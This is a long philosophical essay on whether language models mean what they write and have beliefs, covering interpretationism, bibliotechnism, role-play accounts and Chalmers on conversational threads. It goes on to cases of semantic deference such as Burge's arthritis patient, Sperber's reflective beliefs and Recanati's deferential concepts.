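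Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to anything that behaves. According to interpretationism, the view associated with both philosophers, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, roughly define a good explanation as one that is much simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately enough across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise.

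They illustrate this with an apple and a cup of coffee. When an apple falls, "it wanted to reach the ground" is about as simple an explanation as gravity, but it predicts less well, since we might expect an apple with that desire to wriggle free when a branch caught it. When a woman buys a coffee, a biologist could in principle explain this by describing her cells, but that explanation would be vastly more complicated than "she wanted coffee and thought that this was the way to get it", and for most purposes it would predict little more.

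### One sentence on cue

Suppose a lock-keeper's parrot squawks "The river is rising" whenever the kitchen door opens. If the bird believed this and wanted people to know, it should stop when the water fell, sometimes put the point in other words, and react when told that the river was calm. It does none of these things, so the opening of the door explains the squawk more simply and accurately than a belief about the river and a wish to share it.

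An interpreter also cannot tell which belief the squawk expresses. "The door is open", "Feed me" and "Hello" fit the bird's behaviour at least as well as anything about a river. A speaker's other sentences normally help narrow the choice, but the parrot has only one. An interpretationist can therefore conclude, without examining the parrot's brain, that it is not a speaker.

The parrot can still have a mind. A bird that walks to its dish wants seed and expects to find some, and Lederman and Mahowald are willing to attribute beliefs to rabbits, spiders and possibly fish. The parrot that says "hello" because visitors then come over is an intermediate case. It makes the sound on purpose, to get company. But we can explain everything it does by saying "it thinks this noise brings people", and adding "it is greeting them" doesn't help us predict anything more.

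Many philosophers distrust any test that ignores how a system works inside. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses exactly like an adult human by looking up good answers that a large and clever team wrote in advance for anything a judge might say. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus that Blockhead would not be intelligent.

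Blockhead seems to pass the interpretationist's test, because explaining its answers without mentioning beliefs would require setting out its enormous table. If a judge could choose from only a hundred remarks at each turn, a table covering twenty turns would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. An interpretationist might reply that nobody could build such a thing, or that the beliefs behind the answers belong to the team that wrote them. The second reply is more plausible, but it concedes that we sometimes need to know where a system's answers came from. One could similarly suggest that the beliefs behind a language model's answers belong to the people who wrote the text it learned from.

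### The photocopier and derived meaning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have written without adding ideas. Lederman and Mahowald call this view "bibliotechnism" and spend half their paper defending it.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet because of what she believes and intends. The same name in a printed copy of her book refers to him only because hers did. Lederman and Mahowald call the first kind of meaning basic and the second derived. Derived meaning doesn't require anyone to supervise the copying. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the copies are still about Shakespeare. By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. If a language model is like a library, then any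 meaning its text has must be derived.

But models write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original for them to copy. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty by considering simpler programs, including one that prints single words drawn at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, just as a photocopy of the word would. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the result is no more a sentence than sand blown into the same shape by the wind, because nothing in the process combines the words into a sentence.

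Another program replaces the names in a sentence that somebody wrote. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever considered it, but it is meaningful. Its words and its structure come from different originals.

The program must therefore pass on the right feature of the text it received. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough two-part test.

1. Given text that has the feature, would the program reliably produce text that has it?
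2. Given text that lacks the feature, would it reliably produce text that lacks it?

The proposed criterion is intelligibility rather than grammaticality, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. A new sentence therefore inherits the meanings of its words from the training text, along with whatever holds them together. This is so even though the network works with numbers and fragments of words, just as a photocopier reproduces words even though it responds only to ink.

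### Does training preserve meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because the copier doesn't change the text. If someone copied out a book by hand with enough serious mistakes, the copy would no longer convey what the author meant, and a photograph of an ant's track means no more than the track does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training a model doesn't preserve meaning, using English\*, the imaginary language whose texts have the same patterns as English texts but different meanings. Training on English\* would plausibly produce the same model as training on English, so they conclude that a model's outputs depend on patterns that happen to accompany intelligible text, not on intelligibility itself.

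However, people who speak English\* would understand both the books in the training data and the model's new sentences. The example changes what the text means but leaves it intelligible, so it doesn't carry out the second part of Lederman and Mahowald's test, which requires gibberish. A photocopier is in the same position as the model. It would print the same marks from a page of English\* as from a page of English that looked just like it. Each copy would still mean what its original meant, so a process can evidently pass on meaning without responding to it.

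Hattiangadi and Schoubye also present a dilemma about the word "intelligible". It may mean only that someone could understand the text by the conventions of some possible language. Any marks meet that standard, so the model's outputs would have only the ersatz meaning that readers supply by pretending. Or it may mean that a reader's interpretation matches the producer's, in which case the outputs don't qualify, because the model has no interpretation to match.

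Taken strictly, the second option would make photocopies unintelligible too, since the copier has no interpretation either. Presumably the reader of a photocopy has to match the original author's interpretation. But a language model differs from a copier, because Rachel Carson meant every sentence in a copy of *Silent Spring*, whereas nobody may ever have meant the sentence that a model has just put together. Lederman and Mahowald have to say that old words in a familiar kind of arrangement are enough. Anyone who thinks that every sentence needs its own intention will disagree.

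### A new name for a new thing

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the account they have just defended. Their first example is "Marion Starlight", a name GPT-4 invented for a historical figure who seems to be Robespierre. GPT-4 wrote that Starlight was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Probably nobody had ever called Robespierre by that name, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

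The point is clearer in another task, where a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then describes the picture with those names. If the picture is new, its parts didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this, without measuring how well, and ask where the meaning of the new names could come from if models have no intentions. They consider four groups of people as possible sources.

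1. *People who rate answers during later training.* But models that haven't had this training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect them to do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to meaning.
2. *The people who built the model.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to count as temperatures. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
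3. *The user.* But the same request could reach the model by chance, from a program that generates requests at random.
4. *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion. But a reader would understand the same words just as well if the wind had written them in sand.

Stone and Stojnić have another reason to doubt the second suggestion. The word "you" in a bank's form letter refers to a customer whom the system's designers never met, and their intentions for the letter explain how. No designer has made a comparable decision about the phrases in a chatbot's replies.

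Apart from the name, the text about Marion Starlight consists of old words. If their meaning is derived, they describe someone, and the name could also refer to whoever fits that description. This works well for the picture, since "the circle on the left" is an old phrase and picks out a new circle. It works less well for Robespierre, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something other than the description must make it do so.

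An interpretationist might say that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This intention would explain what it wrote and predict its answers to further questions, for example that Marion Starlight was a lawyer from Arras. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an explanation of this kind is simpler than a version of bibliotechnism with extra clauses to cover new names. One could test it by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who the person was. If GPT-4 always named Robespierre, the supposed intention would help explain its answers. If it named Saint-Just one time in three, it would be hard to maintain that it had anyone in particular in mind.

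They draw a cautious conclusion from all this. Many philosophers reject interpretationism, but someone who gives it some chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. If *A* is the claim that they do and *I* is interpretationism, then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) + *P*(not *I*) × *P*(*A* | not *I*).

Suppose a reader thinks interpretationism has a one in four chance of being true, and the new names raise her estimate of *P*(*A* | *I*) from 0.2 to 0.6. If nothing else changes, her confidence in *A* goes up by 0.25 × 0.4, or ten percentage points.

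English\* is a bigger problem here than it was for the photocopier. If a model only exchanges text, everything it writes can be interpreted equally well as English or as English\*, and in English\* the name "Marion Starlight" might refer to a kind of soup. Davidson's interpreter avoids this problem by watching what speakers respond to. Someone interpreting a chatbot could consider which community its training text came from, or what happens when it acts. If a user asks an assistant to book a train to Madrid and it does, the booking gives the English interpretation some support that the English\* interpretation lacks.

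### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever argue for a much bolder conclusion, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. In their view, ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They think it makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands. They also think it knows, believes and wants things, and that it makes plans and acts on them.

Their argument begins with an observation they think anyone can make. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If someone corrects it about who wrote a book, it admits the mistake and revises its answer. The rest of the argument connects abilities like these to other abilities.

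1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and whatever it knows it also believes.
3. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
4. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Like interpretationists, Cappelen and Dever think one can discover a mind by talking to it, but they don't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of the mind. They point out that people find out about each other's minds without probing neurons or consulting a theory, and ask why language models should be different. They take no position on whether an action must by its nature involve an intention. They need only the claim that when we see an action, we can reasonably infer an intention unless there is strong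 evidence against it. They also leave consciousness out of the book.

The argument's obvious weak point is its first step. A speaking clock "answers" the question of what time it is, and nobody infers that it has goals. If ChatGPT answers questions only in that sense, the rest of the argument has no support. Cappelen and Dever are right that describing the machinery doesn't settle whether it does. Predicting text doesn't make a model "just autocomplete", any more than playing basketball makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. But this only removes an objection. The difference between ChatGPT and the clock has to come from the range of things ChatGPT can do with its answers, such as defending them or drawing conclusions from them.

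They also discuss cases of inconsistent behaviour. ChatGPT 3.5 told them that Dave Yeates had walked across the English Channel in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes, and immediately afterwards that nobody could cross the Channel on foot. They reply that people also contradict themselves and make things up, and that we don't conclude that people have no minds. That is true, but an interpreter still can't find one set of beliefs about the Channel that explains both answers. The example comes from an old model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

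Stone and Stojnić, who doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, object that Cappelen and Dever never say what these intentions would be, or where Grice's account of them went wrong. Philosophers usually distinguish an intention from a mere goal, because intending involves settling on a plan. A person who has decided to take the nine o'clock train, for example, stops comparing it with the others and starts packing. Stone and Stojnić see nothing in a chatbot that clearly corresponds to settling on a message, since its training only makes high-scoring text more probable. They don't think this changes when newer systems write out long working before answering, because the same scoring still guides the result.

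Cappelen and Dever could reply that people recognised intentions for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of them. But Grice's analysis was meant to separate telling someone something from other ways of getting them to believe it, and observing that ChatGPT "answers" doesn't show which of these it is doing. More specific behaviour might show this. If a user misunderstands a reply, and the chatbot notices and keeps rephrasing it until the user understands the original point, it is at least behaving as though it had a particular message to convey.

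### An actor who never leaves the stage

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, as an actor does. On this account, when it writes "I'm glad that helped," the character is glad, but we can't infer anything about the system from that. In a more complicated version, they described the system as "a superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters". Roughly, the model's probabilities for what comes next reflect all the characters that could have produced the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

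Cappelen and Dever object that playing a part requires more psychology than believing what one says. An actor has to know the part, decide to play it and work out what the character would say. If Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, only plays someone who thinks that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it seems to need hidden beliefs and plans about the performance. They would rather credit it with the obvious belief that Madrid is the capital.

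This argument works against the comparison with an actor, but it is weaker if the system only simulates a character. A weather program can simulate a storm without intending anything. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan writes of "role-playing or simulating" an entity with beliefs as though the two were alternatives, and he describes the underlying model as a simulator. If he needs only simulation, he doesn't have to claim that the system has plans, as an actor does.

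Suppose such a character tells a user that the river is rising. It isn't obvious whether anyone has used these words, quoted them or only pretended to say them. They are unlike a quotation, because the system isn't saying anything about the words or attributing them to anyone, whereas a novelist attributes words to a character when she writes "he said" after a line of dialogue. Pretence needs someone to do the pretending, and that could be the user but not a mere simulator.

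The philosopher Fintan Mallory has argued that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in a kind of make-believe, in which they treat the chatbot as a fictional character who can make assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes the prompts and replies as props, like the sticks in a children's sword fight, in a game of pretending that the chatbot has beliefs and is telling us about them. Users needn't notice that they are playing, just as someone told to look at Orion's belt can find the three stars without thinking of the hunter.

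Cappelen and Dever answer that make-believe leaves its players some freedom. When a stick breaks, the children can decide that the sword has broken, or carry on as if it were whole. We can't choose to count Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a question about Hitchcock films, or as a remark about Madrid in the 1400s. This counts against the comparison with children's games. But people who find their way around the sky have no such freedom either, because everyone already agrees which stars make up the belt. Make-believe that has become a convention might feel much the same as simple belief to the people taking part.

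*Chatting with Bots* (2024) raises a different worry. Mallory compares learning from a chatbot with learning from scientific models, which also describe things that don't exist, such as frictionless planes. If all such descriptions are fiction, the contrast between literal and fictional asserters no longer tells us much.

The words keep their ordinary meaning no matter who is pretending. A user who carries his furniture upstairs because of the reply has taken it to be about a river, and even on Mallory's view the game works only because the words are about a river. So the words seem to be used, at least within the game, but it remains unclear who is using them.

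We can distinguish a human actor's beliefs from his character's by watching how he behaves offstage. If he announces during a play that the river is rising, he doesn't buy sandbags afterwards. An interpretationist can say that his whole life, including his hours on stage, makes most sense if he has ordinary beliefs of his own and wants to give a good performance.

Suppose the performance never ends. A spy may live under a false identity for forty years, but he has a reason to, and there are circumstances in which he would drop it. If he had no reason and would never drop it in any circumstances, it would be hard to say what was false about the identity. The same would be true of a character that a system kept up everywhere, in what it did as well as what it said. An interpretationist would regard that character as simply a speaker. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular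 kind of inner working, could still say something was missing.

Shanahan doesn't treat the difference as fixed. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow "the gap between role play and authenticity". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that we gradually need less caution with the word "belief" as developers give systems cameras, web access and the ability to run programs. A system that handles only text can't check whether the pot in front of you is full of water, but one with a camera can, which brings it closer to the creatures for whom we developed the word.

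But the networks behind current assistants don't always write as the same character. If a user asks for a story narrated by someone who thinks the earth is flat, the same network that writes as the assistant will produce a fluent defence of that opinion. So no single set of beliefs about the earth explains everything the network writes, though the assistant character and the flat-earther may each have beliefs that explain what that character says.

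### What has the beliefs?

Interpretationists therefore have to say what they are crediting with beliefs. David Chalmers addresses this in a talk that the Simons Foundation lists as *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He first sets aside whether models really believe anything. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not real belief requires more. Bay Area Science's announcement for a May 2026 version of the talk describes the things we talk to as "at least quasi-agents".

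According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers considers four candidates for the LLM interlocutor: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over several machines, and a thread, which is tied to one conversation and can pass from machine to machine. Chalmers chooses the thread.

An interpreter would also have reason to treat each conversation as a separate speaker. The model takes part in many conversations at once, and may be a flat-earther in one and a geographer in another. One machine can serve many users, and different machines can produce successive replies to the same user. The replies fit together best within a single conversation, where each depends on what came before. Chalmers compares this separation between conversations to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories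 at work and another at home.

Congdon thinks that the search for where the agent physically resides fails, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. For a strict interpretationist, that question is mostly settled, because having a belief is just being interpretable in the right way. The prefix "quasi-" is useful mainly to people who doubt this.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) drops the prefix and attributes the mind to the character. It follows Dennett in holding that a thing has mental states if and only if we can predict its behaviour efficiently by attributing them to it. Jonathan Birch had assumed that any mind a character had would have to be inside the particular model simulating the character. On the paper's account, the character would remain the same mind even if several models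 took turns producing its replies, because its pattern of behaviour would be the same.

This view has to account for human improvisers. When a comedian answers questions from the audience as a pompous duke, we can also predict the answers by attributing beliefs to the duke, but nobody thinks two minds are on the stage. The natural answer is that the comedian's own beliefs and desires explain everything the duke says, and much else. The 2026 paper rejects the corresponding description of chatbots, in which a model with a mind helps to simulate a character without one. It also rejects the idea that the user is only playing a game with himself. Whether it is right to reject that description of chatbots depends on whether the network has beliefs and aims of its own that explain all its characters together, as the comedian's do.

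A user can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue in a different direction, which splits one thread into two with a shared past and perhaps opposite opinions. This hardly matters for the meaning of a single reply, since the reply and the next few questions about it belong to one thread. It matters more for promises and assertions, because a user can only hold a speaker to what it said last week by finding the same speaker again. Unless some memory carries over, a user who opens a new conversation is talking to a different speaker.

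## Whether people mean words they repeat without understanding

People often say words they couldn't explain. A patient repeats a diagnosis to his wife, and a bridegroom makes his vows in sixteenth-century English by repeating them after a priest. These speakers have beliefs and intentions, can reason, and learned their language from people who were using it, so if one of them fails to mean a word, the reason can't be that he lacks a mind. Their cases help show how much understanding each of the four views requires.

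### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979 the American philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who knows a fair amount about his arthritis but is wrong about what the word covers. The man rightly thinks he has had arthritis in his ankles for a long time, and he comes to think he now has it in his thigh too. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts that the man simply gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

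The man takes the doctor to have contradicted him, which suggests that he had been talking about arthritis and had said something false about it. If he had meant a disease he had defined himself, one that can affect thighs, the doctor's remark would not have contradicted him.

Burge then imagines the same man in a different community, in steps quoted in course notes from MIT. In this community, nobody has singled out arthritis as a family of diseases, or only specialists have a word for it, and people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in the man's thigh. The man has the same aches and makes the same sounds, but "I have arthritis in my thigh" may be true there. Burge concludes that the man in this community lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs we would report with our word "arthritis".

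This conclusion applies to thoughts as well as words. Putnam had said that meanings "just ain't in the head", which suggests that a person and his double differ only in their surroundings. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge shows that their thoughts differ, so what is in their heads differs too, although their surroundings help determine what they think.

Critics have two obvious replies. They can accept that the man's word refers to the joint disease but say that his belief has a different content from his sentence. Or they can say that he has his own concept, which also covers ailments in the thigh, and that his belief is true. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument falls far short of showing what both its supporters and its critics have taken it to show.

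The second reply explains the rest of the conversation badly, though interpretationists may like it because it makes the man right about his own thigh. It implies that when the doctor corrected him, he changed what he meant by a word and didn't change his mind about arthritis. Inferentialists have less trouble with the case. The man knows that arthritis is a painful disease that affects ankles, and he has one inference wrong. Since Brandom requires mastery of only some of a concept's connections, the man can mean arthritis by the word, and the doctor can hold him responsible for the inference he got wrong.

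An example in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns 2020) is harder for the view that words need a speaker's intention. A man who tends to confuse the words "courgette" and "cucumber" puts cucumbers in the fridge and says that there are courgettes in the fridge. What he says is false, although he had the cucumbers in mind. It isn't a slip of the tongue, because he might well say the same thing tomorrow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain a speaker's implicit intention by the concept that leads her to speak, here the concept of a cucumber. To count the man's statement as false, they would need to add a standing intention to use words as other people do, and let it override his own link between word and concept.

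Speakers do seem to have something like this intention. Thuns points out that they are willing to let others correct them about what words mean and accept that they may have said something they hadn't grasped.

### Believing what the teacher says

Burge's patient knows quite a lot about arthritis, but a pupil may know almost nothing about what she repeats. The anthropologist Dan Sperber gives the example of Lisa, whose science teacher says there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now Lisa has taken "Sun" to be the name of a single thing, and she doesn't know what "a sun" would be. But she trusts her teacher, so she will repeat the sentence and agree with anyone else who says it.

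According to Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, whether she believes it depends on which of two ways of holding something true we mean. The mind has a store of facts, which he calls a data-base, and freely uses anything in it as a premise. When "a cat is approaching" enters a mouse's data-base, the mouse runs. A person who hears the doorbell immediately believes that someone is at the door, without considering why. Sperber calls such beliefs intuitive.

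People can also have beliefs about representations, such as what somebody thinks or says. Mary may believe that Peter believes that the earth is flat. She then has the idea of a flat earth only as part of a belief about Peter, so she won't rely on it when planning a voyage. Sometimes the surrounding belief is a reason to accept the idea it contains. Let *R* be a representation and *V* a context such as "My teacher, who knows about these things, said that...". If Lisa intuitively believes *V*(*R*), then she has what Sperber calls a reflective belief in *R*. Scripture or a mathematical proof can also serve as *V*.

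With ordinary information, people often take *R* out of its context. When a railway clerk tells a traveller that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, the traveller soon believes that it leaves at 11:45, and may forget who told him. Lisa can't do this, because she has no concept to replace "suns". Her data-base can contain the belief that there are millions of things like the Sun, and can also contain the belief that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that.

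Understanding each word isn't always enough either. Bob hears in Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. We can suppose he knows all of these words, but he has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for three to be one in this way. He believes the sentence must be true, whatever it means.

Sperber argues against the view that reflective belief is only a stage on the way to ordinary belief, and that people always add what a trusted source says to their store of facts. He calls this supposed habit "disquotational incontinence". He had argued earlier that it would be dangerous, since someone who freely combined half-understood sentences with his other beliefs could contradict himself without noticing. But he admits that minds may just be badly designed. His newer argument is that people have a limited stock of concepts at any time, but can put anything in quotation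 marks, including a foreign word or a noise. They can therefore accept a sentence as true without being able to represent what it says. Lisa, for example, can think about the concept of a sun but can't yet use it in her thinking.

We could refuse to call this belief. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, hold that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and they distinguish the conventional meaning of a person's sentence from the content of the belief she expresses with it. Sperber replies that on a strict standard nobody would believe in the holy mysteries, which are by definition beyond human understanding, and many of the beliefs anthropologists study would no longer count as beliefs, though he doesn't much mind which word we use. Moya and Grimaltos's distinction is still useful, because the conventional meaning of Lisa's sentence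 about the universe goes beyond what she believes.

Sperber insists that Lisa partly understands what she says, unlike someone who repeats a Latin formula, because she will infer from it that there are many suns. His definition of a half-understood belief, in Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, also depends on inference. For example, Bill knows little economics but believes that a budget deficit is bad. However firmly he believes it, he has only limited commitments about what it presupposes and what follows from it.

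The same post describes a child who has just learned from her teacher that negative numbers exist. She knows that people write them with a minus sign and can use them in sums, but they don't fit with what she thought numbers were. Sperber says she half-understands them. An inferentialist might say that learning to do the sums is most of understanding negative numbers, and that her puzzlement will pass once she has done enough of them.

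### A word in mental quotation marks

Sperber's account leaves it unclear what a half-understood sentence means when the pupil says it, as opposed to the teacher. The French philosopher François Recanati addressed this question in "Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?" (1997). His example is a student who has heard from a teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche can name a whole by one of its parts, as in "all hands on deck". As De Brabanter and Leclercq describe the student in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (2023), he knows only that a synecdoche is a figure of speech.

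Recanati's proposal, which he restates in Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, is that the student's mind puts the unknown word in something like quotation marks, together with a pointer to someone who understands it. If *s* is the word and *x* is that person, the student has a concept

*Rₓ*(*s*),

whose content is whatever content *s* has for *x*. Recanati calls *R* the deferential operator.

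The proposal relies on a distinction between a word's "character" and its "content". The content is what the word contributes on a particular occasion, and the character is the rule that determines this from the circumstances in which someone uses the word. When a doctor tells a woman "You have arthritis" and she tells her husband "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" have different characters but refer to the same woman. Recanati thinks that "arthritis" works in a similar way if she has no idea what arthritis is. Her rule is "whatever the doctor calls 'arthritis'", and the doctor's rule is different, but both pick out the same disease.

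So the repeated word works partly as a quotation. The rule mentions the word, but the resulting thought is about the disease. Keith Donnellan, an American philosopher, preferred a simpler account, on which the woman says that she has arthritis but believes only that she has some ailment that the doctor calls "arthritis". Recanati agrees with him about what she says but not about what she believes, and his reason is clearest with elms. If people had called beeches "elms", the description "tree called an elm" would have applied to beeches, whereas a thought about elms is about elms whatever people call them.

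One of Andrew Woodfield's objections concerns a pupil, Alf, whose teacher wrongly uses "synecdoche" for all metonymies, a wider class of figures that includes synecdoches. Alf repeats his teacher's claim that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist tells him that it contains very few, and Alf accepts this. Clearly, Alf has changed his mind about synecdoches. But according to Recanati's formula, his first remark was about metonymies, because that is what his teacher meant, so the linguist didn't contradict him and Alf only changed the subject when he backed down.

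Thuns answers this objection with a distinction taken from De Brabanter and colleagues. Relying on someone's judgement about the facts is different from relying on others for what a word means. Someone who follows a silent hunter tracking a deer relies on her judgement without any words. Alf relied on his teacher's judgement about Cicero and then on the linguist's, but for the meaning of "synecdoche" he relied throughout on the community of experts in rhetoric. Similarly, a patient can trust a doctor who is good at diagnosing arthritis but has many false beliefs about it, without having to mean by "arthritis" whatever that doctor means. This seems right, and it brings Recanati's view closer to the externalist idea that a word gets its meaning from a whole community of speakers.

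Woodfield also objected that people come to understand a word gradually, whereas quotation marks are either there or not. He was willing to accept the deferential operator when a speaker knows he doesn't understand a word he is using, such as a diner who speaks no Czech and orders "kachna" (duck) from a menu. He denied that children and other learners normally do anything like this.

Recanati concedes that his original proposal can't explain this gradual change. He considers saying that the mind only treats an unknown word as if it were in quotation marks, but rejects this because he thinks an uninterpreted sound can't be part of a thought. He concludes that a public word is itself a kind of concept, which a person acquires by picking up the word. At first, its content depends entirely on other speakers. If someone who has picked up the word "elm" later learns to recognise elms, she forms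 another concept of them, and the two gradually merge, much as concepts do when someone realises that the object in front of him is the one he saw the other day. Recanati admits that he doesn't know how they merge.

On the revised view, it is rather easy to acquire a concept. Recanati quotes Millikan telling her readers that she has just given them a concept of African dormice by mentioning the animals. But she assumes that they can tell from the name what sorts of questions they might reasonably ask about dormice. A parrot that has picked up the word "dormice" has no such questions, so the revised view doesn't have to credit it with a concept.

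Recanati also holds that deference must end with people who use the word without relying on others. Woodfield imagines a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", although nobody, including the guru, understands the phrase. On Recanati's view, each member's concept has a rule for determining its content, but the rule yields none, so the members have no belief here that could be true or false.

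Thuns thinks the requirement is too strict, because experts often defer to one another and new evidence can always change who defers to whom. He argues that we could keep the requirement only by letting today's speakers defer to an idealised future community, which he considers too great a concession. But even if deference never ends, we can still distinguish the sect from medicine. As Thuns notes, Putnam thought that water itself, rather than any chemist, ultimately determines what "water" means. Similarly, doctors who defer to one another in a circle still have patients with inflamed joints to examine, while the sect has nothing comparable for its phrase to be about.

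### Knowing that a sentence is true

A pupil who trusts her teacher may learn very little, even when the teacher is right and knows what she is talking about. The British philosopher Michael Dummett stressed the difference between knowing that a sentence is true and knowing what it means.

Suppose a tourist in Prague who knows no Czech finds a notice on his hotel door that says, in Czech, that the river is rising. The manager, who is honest and well informed, tells him in English, "I'm afraid that's true," and hurries away. The tourist now knows that the sentence on the notice is true, but not that the river is rising, so he leaves his car on the embankment. He could copy the sentence correctly, or safely bet a large sum on its truth. But he couldn't say what would count against it, and if he heard on the radio, in English, that the river was falling, he wouldn't notice any conflict.

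Giving the tourist a rule for when the sentence on the notice is true wouldn't help if the rule were also in Czech. Any sentence of the form "'*S*' is true if and only if *S*" looks trivially correct, so he could accept such a rule with Czech words in both places and still not know that he has to move his car. To learn what the notice means, he needs the rule in words he understands.

Now suppose he reads the notice aloud to a Czech guest who has lost her glasses. He pronounces it well enough for her to understand, and she runs out to move her own car. She has learned from him something he doesn't know. The sentence evidently kept its meaning when he read it out, but it would be odd to say that he told her the river was rising. On Grice's analysis, he would have to intend her to believe that the river was rising. He does intend her to find out what the notice says, but he doesn't know what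 she will come to believe. Inferentialists can treat his words as Brandom treats the parrot's squawk, since only other people can draw conclusions from them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a milder version of the tourist's situation. Sita overhears someone say "A bat is stuck in the window" and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. When asked later, she says "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the first speaker's intentions determine what she has reported, and that she plausibly doesn't know the literal content of her own report. She knows more than the tourist, because she has only two possible meanings to choose between, but she too can know that her words are true without knowing exactly what they mean.

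They think people rarely use ambiguous words in this way. They may be right, but the case matters for their theory because the earlier speaker's intention, not Sita's, fixes the meaning of "bat". They say that she must be deferring to him. She therefore contributes only by passing on what he said, whichever kind of bat he meant. This is much less than intending to talk about an animal, and showing that nothing less could connect a speaker's words to someone else's meaning would take a further argument.

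### Vows, oaths and lines in a play

By saying "Someone said", Sita avoids vouching for the bat. Other people take on commitments by repeating words they don't fully understand. In the traditional Anglican wedding service, the bridegroom repeats after the priest a vow that ends "and thereto I plight thee my troth". Many bridegrooms could not say what "troth" is, but the bridegroom, not the priest, makes the promise. A witness who repeats an oath after a court official is in much the same position.

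An actor playing a bridegroom may repeat the wedding vows after an actor playing a priest. Even if he is an expert on sixteenth-century English and can explain what "troth" means, he hasn't promised to be faithful to anybody. So understanding the words isn't what turns repeating them into a promise.

The real bridegroom needs to understand what he is doing, even if he is unsure what a phrase means. In Austin's terms, he may not know the phrase's meaning, but he knows its force, because he knows that he is at his own wedding and that saying these words there is a way of promising. If he thought it was a rehearsal, or spoke no English and believed someone was teaching him a song, we would hesitate to say he had promised anything.

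A groom can't get out of his marriage by saying he never knew what "troth" meant, because he agreed to whatever people ordinarily promise in the ceremony. But if "troth" had turned out to be an old word for a house, and the vow had given the house to the bride's father, he could fairly say he had never agreed to that. He relied on others for the meaning of the word, but he also had a rough idea of what he was promising.

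Austin compares repeating a remark to reading out unfamiliar Latin, and the comparison is right for someone who only repeats. But a bridegroom repeats his vows in order to promise, and copying the words doesn't make them any less a promise.

### Repetition in patients and children

Some people understand far less of what they repeat than the bridegroom does. Norman Geschwind and colleagues (1968) and Whitaker (1976) wrote about isolation of the speech area, a condition in which patients repeat what they hear without comprehending it. If such a patient heard "The river is rising" and repeated it, this would be a human case of mere production, or very close to it.

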